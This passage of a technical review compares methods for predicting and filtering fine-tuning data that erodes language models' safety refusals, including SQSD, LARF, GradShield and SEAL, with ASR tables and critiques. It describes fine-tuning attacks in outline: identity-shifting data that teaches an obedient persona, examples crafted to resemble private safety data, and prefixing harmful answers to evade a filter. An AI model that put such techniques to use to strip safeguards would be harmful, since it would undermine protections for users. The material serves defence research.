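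LARF needs a different explanation, since it uses activations yet still subtracts similarity to refusals. Its complying and refusing reference answers respond to the same requests, so the subtraction tends to cancel what they share, such as topic. Hsiung and colleagues don't subtract anything, so their measure also reflects similarity in topic, length and layout.

The methods also predict different things. LARF and the method of He and colleagues predict which examples will most weaken a given model's refusals. Hsiung and colleagues predict which of several models will keep refusing after training on a given dataset. A harmless dataset could contain little that resembles a harmful answer and still weaken a particular model's refusals because of how that model was safety-trained.

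*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues instead that the damage depends on the structure of the task and is "not similarity based", partly because gradient-based selection finds damaging subsets of benign data that simple similarity measures do not. This is a reasonable objection to predicting damage from overlap alone, but it doesn't explain why the least similar refusals did better so consistently. A difference in the quality of the safety sets might explain that.

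### Screening a customer's dataset

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep a pool of safety-trained models. When a customer uploads a dataset, the provider would compare it with each model's safety training data and fine-tune the model whose safety data is least similar to the upload. If no model were suitable, the provider could reject the job.

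To do this, a provider would need the safety data for every model in the pool, and a single model without safety training to compute all the representations. A developer might have both, but a company that hosts someone else's open model probably wouldn't have the safety data. Hsiung and colleagues trained their own models because of the same obstacle. Safety examples generated by the model itself, as in *GR-SAP*, might work as a substitute, but *GR-SAP* tests them as extra training data, and they might not be accurate enough for screening.

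The provider would also need to know how much similarity is too much. Hsiung and colleagues don't give a threshold or a formula for turning a similarity score into an expected ASR. They kept the customer's dataset fixed and varied the safety data, so their experiments can't show whether similarity predicts which of two customers' datasets is more dangerous for the same model, which a provider would need to know before rejecting a job.

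The experiments come closer to testing the choice between models, but the models they compare differ only in which refusals they were trained on. Models in a real pool would also differ in size, ability and method of safety training, any of which could matter more. The safety training was also fairly simple, with at most 7,774 refusals mixed into ordinary conversations. Commercial models may go through several more stages, and the gap could be larger or smaller for them.

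Choosing a better-matched model would do little to stop a customer with openly harmful data. Even with the least similar refusals, 100 harmful examples raised the ASR to about 70% or more in seven of eight cases. The exception was the larger Gemma with 1,000 refusals, which reached 48.7%. With 5,000 refusals it reached 85.3%, which suggests that something other than the safety data affected those runs.

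Hsiung and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can see a model's safety data could design harmless-looking examples to resemble it, so they recommend keeping that data private. They did not test this attack. To do so, researchers would need to choose fine-tuning examples for their similarity to a fixed safety set. The results would also show whether the similarity measure can compare customers' datasets.

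A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by fine-tuning the model and testing its refusals before releasing it to the customer. In these experiments, fine-tuning on 100 examples took about three minutes, compared with about ten hours on eight GPUs for the safety training. A similarity check would save the most computation on large datasets, where a failed job wastes more.

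## Ranking every example from most to least risky

Fine-tuning a model and testing its refusals shows whether a dataset is dangerous, but choosing which examples to remove requires a score for each one. The scores have to rank the whole dataset, because a developer deciding whether to drop a tenth of the data or a third needs to know how the moderately risky examples compare, as well as which ones are worst.

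Wang and colleagues designed a score for this purpose called SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation). Most earlier methods compare a candidate with harmful examples. SQSD instead uses two copies of the model, one made dangerous by training on harmful examples and one given extra safety training. A candidate scores highly if one training step on it would move the model's weights more towards the dangerous copy than towards the safer one.

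### Directions in weight space

A model's weights form one long vector, so the difference between two versions of a model has a direction. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on 3,000 harmful examples. If its final weights are $\theta_{\text{danger}}$, the danger direction is

$$V_{\text{danger}} = \theta_{\text{danger}} - \theta_0.$$

They made two of these for each model, one using BeaverTails and one using Aegis, another public safety dataset. For the safety direction, $V_{\text{safety}}$, they trained a copy on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of paired answers with safety preferences. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. They trained all the copies with LoRA.

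To check the directions, the researchers moved the original weights part of the way along each one and measured the safety of the replies by their average score from a reward model (a model trained to grade answers) on CategoricalHarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions. Moving along either danger direction made all three models less safe. Moving along the safety direction made Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B safer. Llama-2-7B-Chat was already very safe, and the safety direction had a predictable effect on it only up to about 0.6 of the full distance.

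They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples from Dolly or Alpaca and tracked how far the weights moved along each direction. When Qwen3 trained on Dolly, its weights moved steadily along the danger directions, while its safety fell slowly at first and then collapsed. Llama 2's safety fell in the same two stages on both datasets. Llama 3.1's did so on Dolly but declined more evenly on Alpaca. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or slightly negative, so benign fine-tuning was not simply undoing the change that DPO had made.

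The late collapse makes prediction harder. A training step that does little damage early in a run could do much more once the weights have drifted, and a gradient computed at the start of training can't show this.

Training Qwen3 on 50,000 Alpaca examples instead of 3,000 increased its final drift along the BeaverTails direction from about 8 to 12 and lowered its safety score from 3.8 to −0.3. Ten passes over the larger set involve nearly 17 times as many updates as ten over the smaller one, so the drift grew far more slowly than the amount of training.

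Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who developed a defence called AsFT, define a safety direction as the difference in weights between a safety-aligned model and an unaligned one. Moving the weights along this direction largely preserves safety, but moving them at right angles to it quickly destroys safety, so they call the safe region a "narrow safety basin". This is compatible with the SQSD experiments, in which the benign runs moved nearly at right angles to the safety direction, although the two groups define that direction differently.

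If most sideways movement is harmful, though, the danger direction may not be unusually harmful. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction would help settle this, but the steering test covers only the danger and safety directions.

The type of training could also explain some of the drift. Ordinary fine-tuning on requests and answers produced both the dangerous copies and the models in the benign runs, whereas DPO produced the safer copy. Part of the shared movement might therefore come from adopting a dataset's answer style, not from anything harmful. This affects the explanation more than the score, since an effect that all examples share would not change their order much.

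### How SQSD scores an example

LoRA trains separate matrices in many parts of the network, known as modules. For each module $m$, write $\Delta W_m(z)$ for the change in its weights after one training step on example $z$. In outline, the score is

$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m^{D}(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m^{D}(z)\rVert}\cdot V_{\text{danger},m} \;-\; \sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m^{S}(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m^{S}(z)\rVert}\cdot V_{\text{safety},m}.$$

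The superscripts $D$ and $S$ distinguish the danger step from the safety step because the two start from different weights. Dividing each change by its norm removes the bias towards short answers, and doing so separately for each module stops a few modules from dominating.

Suppose two modules have the same danger direction, (0.6, 0.8). A training step changes one module by (0.03, 0.04) and the other by (−0.003, −0.004). The raw dot products with the danger direction are 0.05 and −0.005, so the total is 0.045, mostly from the larger change. If each change is first scaled to length 1, the dot products are 1 and −1, and the total is zero.

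SQSD is closely related to the two-sided gradient score of He and colleagues. If the dangerous copy had taken one step of plain gradient descent on a batch of harmful examples, $V_{\text{danger}}$ would point opposite to the batch's average gradient. A candidate's step also points opposite to its gradient, so the danger term would measure how well the two gradients align. SQSD replaces that single step with the total movement over a full training run, which can include changes that don't show up in the gradient at the start.

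The first-order estimate gives the danger term another meaning. If one step on $z$ takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then before normalising,

$$(\theta'-\theta)\cdot(\theta_{\text{danger}}-\theta) \approx \eta\left[\ell(z;\theta)-\ell(z;\theta_{\text{danger}})\right].$$

The right-hand side is positive when the dangerous copy assigns the training answer a higher probability than the starting model does. A developer could measure this directly by running each example through the dangerous copy and the safer copy and comparing the losses. That would need no gradients, and it would avoid applying a small-step approximation to the whole distance between two trained models. It would be a useful baseline, but Wang and colleagues don't include it in their comparison.

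The equation also assumes that the step and the direction begin at the same weights, and for the danger term they don't. Wang and colleagues found that the same small change can affect safety much more at some weights than at others, so they look for sensitive places to start. For the safety term, they move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along $V_{\text{safety}}$ and choose a point where the safety score rises quickly:

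$$\frac{\text{Safety}(\alpha+0.1)-\text{Safety}(\alpha-0.1)}{0.2}.$$

The Qwen3 experiments used $\alpha = 0.2$. This ratio was 1.01 at that value, so increasing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the safety score by about 0.2.

For the danger term, they run a pilot fine-tuning on benign data and save the weights every 150 steps. They look for the checkpoint after which safety falls fastest for each unit of movement along the danger direction. For Qwen3, they choose step 5,850, near the end of the pilot run, which takes 6,250 steps (ten passes over 5,000 examples in batches of eight).

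### Five slices of the ranking

To test the full ranking, Wang and colleagues divided each dataset into five slices of 1,000 examples, from riskiest to safest. They used LoRA to fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each slice for ten passes, then used Llama Guard 3 to judge its replies to CategoricalHarmfulQA. They tested three models, two datasets and six scoring methods. These are the ASRs for Qwen3 8B on Dolly, with SQSD using the BeaverTails direction.

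| Score | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| LARF | 84.18% | 70.91% | 12.73% | 18.91% | 1.09% |
| Reward model | 59.82% | 14.91% | 4.55% | 13.82% | 5.45% |
| Self-Inf-N | 48.36% | 34.73% | 7.27% | 36.36% | 20.91% |
| Gradient matching | 3.45% | 28.91% | 38.73% | 22.36% | 15.64% |
| Representation matching | 9.64% | 16.36% | 52.18% | 27.64% | 25.64% |

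SQSD is the only method here whose ASR falls at every step from the riskiest slice to the safest. The slice that gradient matching ranked riskiest was actually the safest of its five, and the most damaging examples were in the middle. Representation matching's ranking was wrong in a similar way. LARF separated the extremes more widely than SQSD and misordered only its third and fourth slices.

The next table covers all six combinations of model and dataset. The gap is the riskiest slice's ASR minus the safest slice's. The last column is the average rank correlation between predicted risk and ASR, calculated from the published figures. A perfect order scores 1, a nearly correct order scores close to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

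| Score | Settings in perfect order | Average gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, BeaverTails direction | 5 of 6 | 55.3 points | 0.97 |
| SQSD, Aegis direction | 5 of 6 | 44.5 points | 0.98 |
| Reward model | 1 of 6 | 43.8 points | 0.65 |
| LARF | 0 of 6 | 33.8 points | 0.38 |
| Gradient matching | 1 of 6 | 6.7 points | 0.12 |
| Self-Inf-N | 0 of 6 | 6.5 points | −0.15 |
| Representation matching | 0 of 6 | 0.6 points | 0.18 |

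A score unrelated to risk would put five different ASRs in the right order about once in 120 attempts. SQSD's 10 successes in 12 settings are therefore very unlikely to be luck, though gradient matching's one success in six could be. SQSD also got the order right in nine of 12 settings on each of two other sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The published table lists a tenth success on HEx-PHI, but the ASR in that row rises from 23.10% to 26.90% between the third and fourth slices, which breaks the order.

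The tables give one figure for each slice and no measure of variation between runs. Some of the successful rankings depend on very small differences. The percentages fit a test of 550 questions, so the three safest Alpaca slices for Llama 2, ranked with the Aegis direction, produced six, three and two harmful replies. Another run could easily reverse that order. Failures can also depend on a few replies. With the BeaverTails direction on the same model and dataset, SQSD missed a perfect ranking because of differences of three replies and one reply.

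At least one of the baseline rows also looks wrong. Self-Inf-N has an ASR of exactly 27.64% for three consecutive slices of Dolly on Llama 3.1, although the same slices gave clearly different results on the other two test sets. If this is a copying error, correcting it would not change the overall conclusion, because Self-Inf-N ranked examples poorly in most settings.

### A reward model that only reads the text

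The reward model is the most surprising baseline because it performs close to SQSD without any access to the model being fine-tuned. It grades how unsafe the text of each request and answer is. Its average gap is 43.8 points, compared with SQSD's overall average of 49.9, and SQSD leads by less than a point with the Aegis direction.

It was especially good at finding the riskiest fifth. Fine-tuning on its riskiest slices gave an average ASR of 51.9%, compared with 49.1% for SQSD with the Aegis direction and 57.2% with the BeaverTails direction. It was less good at finding the safest fifth, where its slices averaged 8.1%, compared with 4.7% for SQSD with Aegis and 1.9% with BeaverTails. It also often misjudged the middle slices. On Alpaca with Llama 3.1, its second slice gave an ASR of 7.45% and its third gave 34.00%.

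Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with Llama Guard, which could identify damaging Dolly examples but not safe ones. Reading the text may therefore give little assurance that the examples that pass are safe. This would help explain why the text filter that Reddy and colleagues tried on Tulu 3 had so little effect.

The reward model comes from the same research project as the preference data behind SQSD's safety direction, so both scores may reflect similar judgements about what is unsafe. The reward model needs much less compute, at one forward pass per example. SQSD needs a dangerous copy, a safer copy, a pilot run and gradients from two sets of weights. That extra work seems worthwhile for finding safe data or ordering the middle of the ranking, but harder to justify just to remove the worst fifth.

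### Whether the older methods had a fair test

He and colleagues tested gradient and representation matching by fine-tuning all of a model's weights on 100 examples for 25 updates. Each run in the five-slice test used LoRA on 1,000 examples for 1,250 updates. A score might be accurate for the worst 100 examples but not for the worst 1,000. Gradients from the original model also have much more time to become out of date over 1,250 updates than over 25.

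The methods also used very different amounts of reference data. Gradient matching used ten harmful requests, whereas each danger direction came from 3,000 harmful examples and the safety direction from a preference dataset of about 10,000. Some of SQSD's advantage might disappear if gradient matching had a larger reference set, particularly since He and colleagues found a large difference between using five harmful examples and ten.

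Wang and colleagues' version of gradient matching also differed from the original. He and colleagues used one average for all their safe answers, while Wang and colleagues subtracted the similarity to two groups of safe answers separately, which gave safe answers about twice as much weight. A candidate whose dot product is 0.8 with the harmful average and 0.6 with each safe average would score 0.2 under the original method but −0.4 under theirs. An example that resembles neither harmful nor safe answers could then outrank this candidate, even though the candidate is closer to the harmful answers than to the safe ones. In describing the baseline, Wang and colleagues also don't mention limiting the gradient to the first ten answer tokens, which Reddy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both identify as part of the method.

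Zhang and colleagues tested gradient matching with that limit and got much better results. They also used LoRA and sets of 1,000 examples, on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The top-ranked examples did more damage than the bottom-ranked ones in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 27.5 points on DirectHarm4. LARF's top-ranked examples also did more damage than its bottom-ranked ones every time.

Their runs were shorter, at about 190 updates, and they appear to have ranked the full datasets. If so, the top 1,000 examples would be about 2% of Alpaca, rather than 20% of a 5,000-example sample. Those differences could account for much of the disagreement. The two studies agree that gradient matching orders the extremes correctly on Llama 3.1, the one model they share. The worst failures in the five-slice test were on Qwen3 and Llama 2. Gradient matching may therefore still be able to identify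 risky data, but its performance clearly depends on the model and how researchers test it.

LARF also failed on only one model, Llama 2, where it produced no useful order. On Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, its average gap was 51.2 points, between SQSD's 46.1 with the Aegis direction and 64.2 with the BeaverTails direction. LARF's layer search started at layer 11 and selected that layer for Llama 2, so searching earlier layers might improve its result there.

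### How far the score is a forecast

These scores are meant to predict damage before training, but SQSD's danger term requires weights from a pilot fine-tuning run. That run used Dolly for all the Dolly rankings and Alpaca for Llama 3.1's Alpaca rankings. To choose which checkpoint's weights to use, a developer has to fine-tune the model on similar data and measure its safety around 40 times during the run. By then the developer already knows that the dataset is dangerous, so SQSD is closer to a way of tracing the damage to particular examples.

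But the pilot may not need to use the same dataset. For Qwen3 and Llama 2, Wang and colleagues ranked Alpaca's examples with weights from a pilot run on Dolly, and the order held in three of the four settings. If that result is reliable, a developer could run one pilot for each model and reuse it for new datasets. The score would then be a real forecast for every dataset after the first.

The choice of checkpoint is a more serious problem. In three of the 12 settings, Wang and colleagues used a checkpoint they list as third or fourth instead of the most sensitive one. They say they did this when the most sensitive checkpoint's scores didn't predict damage consistently across the ranking. Finding this out requires fine-tuning models on the slices and checking the results, which the score was meant to make unnecessary.

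All three of those settings are among SQSD's ten successes. If the most sensitive checkpoint failed in each, SQSD would have kept its order in seven of 12 settings without the substitutions. That is still well ahead of every baseline, but none of the baselines had a comparable second attempt. The true number may be lower, because the labels for Llama 2 are inconsistent. One table lists step 4,050 as its most sensitive checkpoint for the Aegis direction, while another lists it as the fifth most sensitive.

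In a test on Qwen3 and Dolly without a sensitive starting point, the five slices gave ASRs of 38.36%, 28.00%, 10.00%, 10.91% and 1.09%. The gap between the first and last slices fell from 68.7 points to 37.3, but only the third and fourth slices were out of order, by just five replies. So the sensitive starting point makes the worst examples much easier to find, but SQSD can order the data fairly well without one. A version that started from the original weights and needed no pilot would be more useful for forecasting, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

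### What each part of the score contributes

Wang and colleagues tried removing one direction at a time, again on Qwen3 and Dolly.

| Directions used | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger and safety | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| Danger only | 68.36% | 21.27% | 5.82% | 16.36% | 3.82% |
| Safety only | 27.09% | 12.00% | 12.36% | 9.45% | 6.18% |

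The danger direction contributes most to the ranking, and subtracting the safety term mainly improves the middle. By contrast, He and colleagues found that gradient matching didn't work at all without safe answers. This may be because a direction from a full run on 3,000 harmful examples is more specific to harm than the average gradient of ten. It would then overlap less with refusals, leaving less for the safety term to cancel.

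Without normalising, the ranking failed because the score mostly favoured short answers, and those in the top slice averaged 12 tokens. Wang and colleagues traced this bias to two positions in the answer. The model spreads its probability over many possible opening tokens, and it assigns low probability to stopping after only a few words. The high losses at these two positions make up more of the average in a short answer than in a long one, so short answers tend to have a large loss and a large gradient.

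They also ranked Dolly by answer length alone, but length had no consistent relationship with ASR. The 1,000 shortest answers averaged three tokens, yet training Qwen3 on them gave an ASR of only 1.82%, the lowest of the five slices. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Guan and colleagues that very short answers severely weaken refusals, though they used Llama 2 and only 100 examples. LARF must also detect more than length, even though its top-ranked answers tend to be long, because it ordered the same dataset almost perfectly on the same model.

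SQSD's order also held across several learning rates, but the amount of damage changed a lot. Reducing the rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001 cut the riskiest slice's ASR from 71.27% to 13.9%. Developers can therefore use the scores to judge which examples are likely to be worse than others under the same training settings, but not to predict the ASR.

### Using one model's scores for another

The transfer tests used the BeaverTails direction. The table sets them beside the results when each 8-billion-parameter model used its own scores.

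| Scored by | Model trained | Data | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 79.64% | 71.09% | 33.64% | 28.36% | 28.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 79.82% | 57.27% | 37.45% | 5.27% | 4.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Alpaca | 42.55% | 27.27% | 6.55% | 3.82% | 1.64% |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Alpaca | 50.91% | 19.09% | 18.73% | 7.27% | 3.27% |
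| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Dolly | 55.09% | 22.18% | 9.82% | 9.82% | 7.09% |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Dolly | 28.91% | 9.82% | 8.00% | 2.55% | 2.00% |

With the borrowed rankings, the ASR never rises from one slice to the next, although the 14-billion-parameter model has a tie. Wang and colleagues conclude that SQSD captures a risk that doesn't depend on the architecture. The order of the ASRs partly supports this, but their size supports it less.

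Qwen3's scores identified the Dolly examples most damaging to Llama 3.1 about as well as Llama's own scores did, but they were much worse at identifying safe ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the slice that Qwen3's scores ranked safest gave an ASR of 28.00%, nearly six times the 4.73% from the slice that Llama's own scores ranked safest. The comparison is reasonable because the stated training settings, dataset and slice size were the same, although each figure is again from a single run. Even gradient matching, using Llama 3.1 for scoring, found a safer slice than Qwen3's scores did, with an ASR of 16.91%.

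Transfer in the other direction worked much better. Ranking Alpaca with Llama 3.1's scores gave Qwen3 a gap of 40.9 points between the top and bottom slices, compared with 47.6 using Qwen3's own scores. The bottom slice was also slightly safer with Llama 3.1's scores. But this test used a different dataset, so the better transfer could be because Llama 3.1 is a better scorer, Qwen3 is easier to predict, or Alpaca is easier to rank.

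Averaging several models' scores, as Wu and colleagues do with activations, might help SQSD find safe data for a model it hasn't scored. But each added model would need its own dangerous and safer copies.

Wang and colleagues also used Qwen3's LoRA scores to choose data for fine-tuning all of Qwen3's weights. The ASR fell with each step down the risk ranking, from 10.73% to 2.55%. This run used a learning rate one-tenth as high and did much less damage overall, so it offers only limited evidence about full fine-tuning at settings that seriously weaken refusals.

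## Filtering by the predicted effect on a safety score

SQSD needs a dangerous copy of the model to identify the harmful direction in weight space. A more direct approach is to estimate how much safer the fine-tuned model would be without a given example. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter based on this estimate for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data.

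### Leaving one example out

Write $\theta^*$ for the weights after fine-tuning on the whole dataset and $\theta^*_{-z}$ for the weights after fine-tuning without example $z$. Hu and colleagues define the example's Finetuning Implicit Harmfulness Score (FIHS) as

$$\text{FIHS}^*(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Safety}(\theta^*_{-z})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Safety}(\theta^*)\right].$$

Safety is the average score of the model's replies to a set of harmful requests, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance factors such as the order of the data. If average safety is 0.80 with the example and 0.81 without it, the example's FIHS is 0.01.

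Measuring this for 1,000 examples would take 1,001 fine-tuning runs, each repeated many times to average out the noise. Theorem 3.1 in the paper gives an approximation. It assumes that the safety score is differentiable in the weights, that each update has a bounded size, and that the learning rate $\eta$ is small and constant. Write $g$ for whatever the optimiser does to a gradient before taking a step, and $S$ for the safety score on one harmful request. Then

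$$\text{FIHS}^*(z) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[g(\nabla\ell(z;\theta))\cdot\nabla S(\theta)\right] + O(n\eta^2),$$

where $n$ is the number of training steps and the average covers the harmful requests and all the weights the model passes through during training. The published theorem prints "det", for determinant, in place of the dot product. This is a misprint, because the preceding line of the proof and the formula used in practice both have a dot product.

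The gradient of $S$ points in the direction that raises the safety score fastest, and a training step moves the weights along $-g$. If the dot product of $g$ and the gradient of $S$ is positive, the step therefore lowers the score. This is the same first-order estimate as before, with a safety score in place of the loss on a harmful answer.

The proof compares two runs that differ only in whether they include $z$. The extra step changes safety by the amount in the first term. Every later step starts from slightly different weights, which changes its effect on safety by an amount of order $\eta^2$. There are up to $n$ later steps, and their changes add up to the second term.

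That second term is small compared with the first only if $n\eta$ is small, which roughly means that the whole run changes the model's weights little. In the main experiments, $n\eta$ is about 0.04, from some 410 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, but the $O$ notation omits a constant that could be very large in a model with millions of trained weights. The proof also requires gradients to change smoothly as the weights move, which the stated assumptions don't guarantee. The theorem makes the score reasonable for short runs with a low learning rate, but it can't show that the score works for a run that destroys the model's refusals.

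### A safety score made from two words

A count of refusals has no useful gradient, so Hu and colleagues replace it with the model's preference between two possible first words. After a harmful request, "I" usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot", and "Sure" usually begins a compliant answer. Their proxy is

$$S = \text{logit}(\text{I}) - \text{logit}(\text{Sure}),$$

where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If $S$ is 8, "I" is about 3,000 times as likely as "Sure", and if $S$ is 0, they are equally likely.

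Since the loss is a negative log probability, $S$ is also the loss on "Sure" minus the loss on "I". Putting this into the dot product gives

$$\text{FIHS}(z) = g\cdot\nabla\ell(\text{Sure}) - g\cdot\nabla\ell(\text{I}).$$

This has the same form as the two-sided gradient score of He and colleagues, with each reference answer cut to one token. Hu and colleagues start from a different question, but in practice GradShield also measures how closely an example's gradient resembles that of a harmful answer. They don't point this out or compare the two scores in their experiments. They also don't specify $g$ for the scoring step or discuss answer length, so it's unclear whether their score favours short answers as other unnormalised gradient scores do.

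The two words are a good indicator when the training data is openly harmful. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most likely first token for every harmful request on two Llama models and for about 85% of them on Qwen2.5 7B. "Sure" replaced it as the most likely first token within 10 to 25 steps of training on data that included harmful examples. An attacker could try to hide this shift by starting each harmful answer with "I can help with this." When Hu and colleagues tried this, their filter still reduced the ASR from 100% to 7%.

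Benign data could weaken refusals without changing the balance between "I" and "Sure". For example, training on numbered lists could make "1." a much more likely opening and make both words less likely in the same proportion. $S$ would then stay the same even though the model had stopped refusing.

### One request and one set of weights

The theorem averages over many harmful requests and over the weights throughout training. To save computation, GradShield uses one harmful request and only the original model's weights.

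To test whether one request is enough, Hu and colleagues scored 500 examples, 100 from each of five datasets, with each of ten AdvBench requests. Scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from the other nine. But three of the five datasets were harmful or designed to weaken refusals, so part of this correlation could come from differences between datasets. The result doesn't show that two requests would rank Alpaca examples in the same order. The method of He and colleagues worked much worse with five harmful examples than with ten, which is a reason to be cautious about using one.

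That test doesn't address the use of the original weights. Hu and colleagues argue that the original model is suitable because it still refuses harmful requests. Once a model complies with everything, removing one harmful example makes no difference, so the score is no longer informative. They also scored data with models saved partway through fine-tuning. Models that had seen only benign data still filtered well, while those that had seen harmful data soon became useless for filtering. This is good evidence for scoring with a safe model, but it doesn't show that gradients at the start match the average over training that the theorem requires.

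### How GradShield decides what to remove

GradShield first fine-tunes the model on all the customer's data and tests its safety. If the model passes, the provider releases it without scoring any examples. If it fails, GradShield scores every example and looks for a natural cutoff in the scores.

GradShield fits the scores with one bell curve and then with a mixture of two. If two curves fit much better, it treats the higher-scoring group as harmful and removes it. Otherwise, it sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean. On bell-shaped scores, this threshold would remove about 2% of the data, although limits built into the search can force a larger cut. The provider then fine-tunes the original model on the remaining data and tests it again. GradShield lowers the threshold if the model is still unsafe and raises it if the model has become too poor at its task. After a set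 number of failures, the provider rejects the job.

Scoring takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues put the overhead at 25% for a job with four passes, but this excludes retraining. A dataset that fails the first test needs four passes for the first run, one for scoring and up to four for retraining, which can more than double the total time. Hu and colleagues also tested the method on only about 1,000 examples at a time, while Reddy and colleagues apply gradient filtering to nearly a million.

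### Results with harmful examples mixed in

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples from SAMSum, the set of chat summaries, plus 100 examples from one of three sources. The first, LAT-Harmful, pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. The second, Anthropic's red-teaming data, contains toxic conversations. The third is a set of identity-shifting examples, based on a design by Qi and colleagues, which contain nothing openly harmful but teach the model an obedient persona. The table gives the ASR on 100 AdvBench requests, counting any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

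| Defence | LAT-Harmful | Red-teaming | Identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI moderation | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| SafeInstr | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 84% | 2% | 11% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| SEAL | 98% | 15% | not tested |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

GradShield was the only defence that worked well against all three, though SafeInstr and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment did better on the red-teaming data. All the defences left summary quality almost unchanged. The identity-shifting figures are averages over five runs, and the others appear to come from single runs.

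With LAT-Harmful mixed into four other datasets, the ASR was between 96% and 99% without a defence and at most 5% with GradShield. Task accuracy changed from 92% to 91% on news classification, from 83% to 87% on GSM8K, and from 97% to 94% and from 81% to 79% on two sets of science questions. Each figure comes from 100 test questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. GradShield also reduced the ASR to 1% or less on three other models, but Hu and colleagues don't test whether one model's scores work for another.

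The filter works less well when harmful examples are common. When 50% of the data was harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after two. When 90% was harmful, the ASR was 95% after one round and 25% after two.

### What the experiments show about benign data

Hu and colleagues never fine-tune a model on purely benign data filtered by their score. They show that SAMSum and Alpaca examples generally score lower than examples from the three sources meant to weaken refusals, and that training on a single benign example barely changed the two-word proxy, while training on a single harmful example lowered it sharply. Both results help separate harmful data from benign data, but a developer with a purely benign dataset needs to know which of its examples would weaken refusals most.

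The model's harm rating also stayed near 1, the safest value, throughout their longer benign run, so there was no noticeable damage for a filter to prevent. A proper test would rank the examples in Alpaca or Dolly by FIHS and fine-tune on bands from the top to the bottom of the ranking. Until someone does this, the best guide is probably the closely related score of He and colleagues, which has a mixed record on benign data.

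### SEAL: learning which examples to keep

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight for every training example instead of calculating its effect with a formula. They look for weights such that a model trained on the weighted data also fits a separate set of safe examples. With safe examples $s_1,\dots,s_M$, candidates $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and weights $\sigma_j(\omega)$, the problem is

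$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(\theta^*(\omega);s_i), \qquad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_j).$$

The inner problem, on the right, trains the model on the weighted candidates. The outer problem adjusts the candidates' weights to lower the trained model's loss on the safe examples.

Solving the inner problem again after every change of weights would be far too slow, so SEAL trains two copies of the model in parallel. One is trained on both the safe examples and the candidates, and the other on the candidates alone. If a candidate's loss is 2.0 in the first copy and 1.2 in the second, training on the safe data has probably interfered with learning that candidate, so SEAL lowers its weight. At the end, SEAL keeps a chosen share of the candidates, taking those with the highest weights.

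The experiments use a version that needs less compute because it drops the second copy and assumes its loss would be near zero. SEAL then lowers a candidate's weight if it is hard for the first copy to fit, whether or not it conflicts with the safe data. This may explain some of the published rankings, where the examples near the bottom include both advice about training a dog to attack people and a harmless sentence saying that the European University Association has its headquarters in Brussels.

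In the main test, SEAL removed the bottom fifth of a mix of 90,000 ordinary instructions from SlimOrca and 22,000 potentially unsafe examples. GPT-4 then compared each filtered model's replies with those of a model trained on all the data. On HEx-PHI, with Llama 3 8B, it preferred the SEAL model's replies 69.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for random removal. Averaged over three test sets, SEAL's advantage over random removal was about 8.5 percentage points.

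These win rates can't be converted into an ASR, because one refusal can win against another. The setup also suits SEAL unusually well. The unsafe examples make up almost exactly a fifth of the data, and the "safe" set consists of additional SlimOrca data, so the ranker could succeed by detecting which examples come from a different source.

On benign data, SEAL did about as well as random removal. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 90% of a harmless instruction set, using Alpaca as the safe data. SEAL's win rate on HEx-PHI was 52.6%, compared with 53.5% for random removal. Its average over the three test sets was less than a point higher than random removal's.

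In a transfer test on the mixed data, they trained the ranker with the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini and used its ranking to filter the data for fine-tuning a different 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping the top 80% improved the safety win rate by 19.1 points over no filtering, compared with 5.0 for a random 80%. Keeping only the top 20% improved it by 14.2 points, compared with 15.2 for a random 20%. The transferred ranking therefore helped to discard the worst examples but not to find an especially safe subset. Training the ranker took 20 hours, while fine-tuning on all the data took 16, and *Antibody* (2026) points out that each new dataset needs its own ranker.

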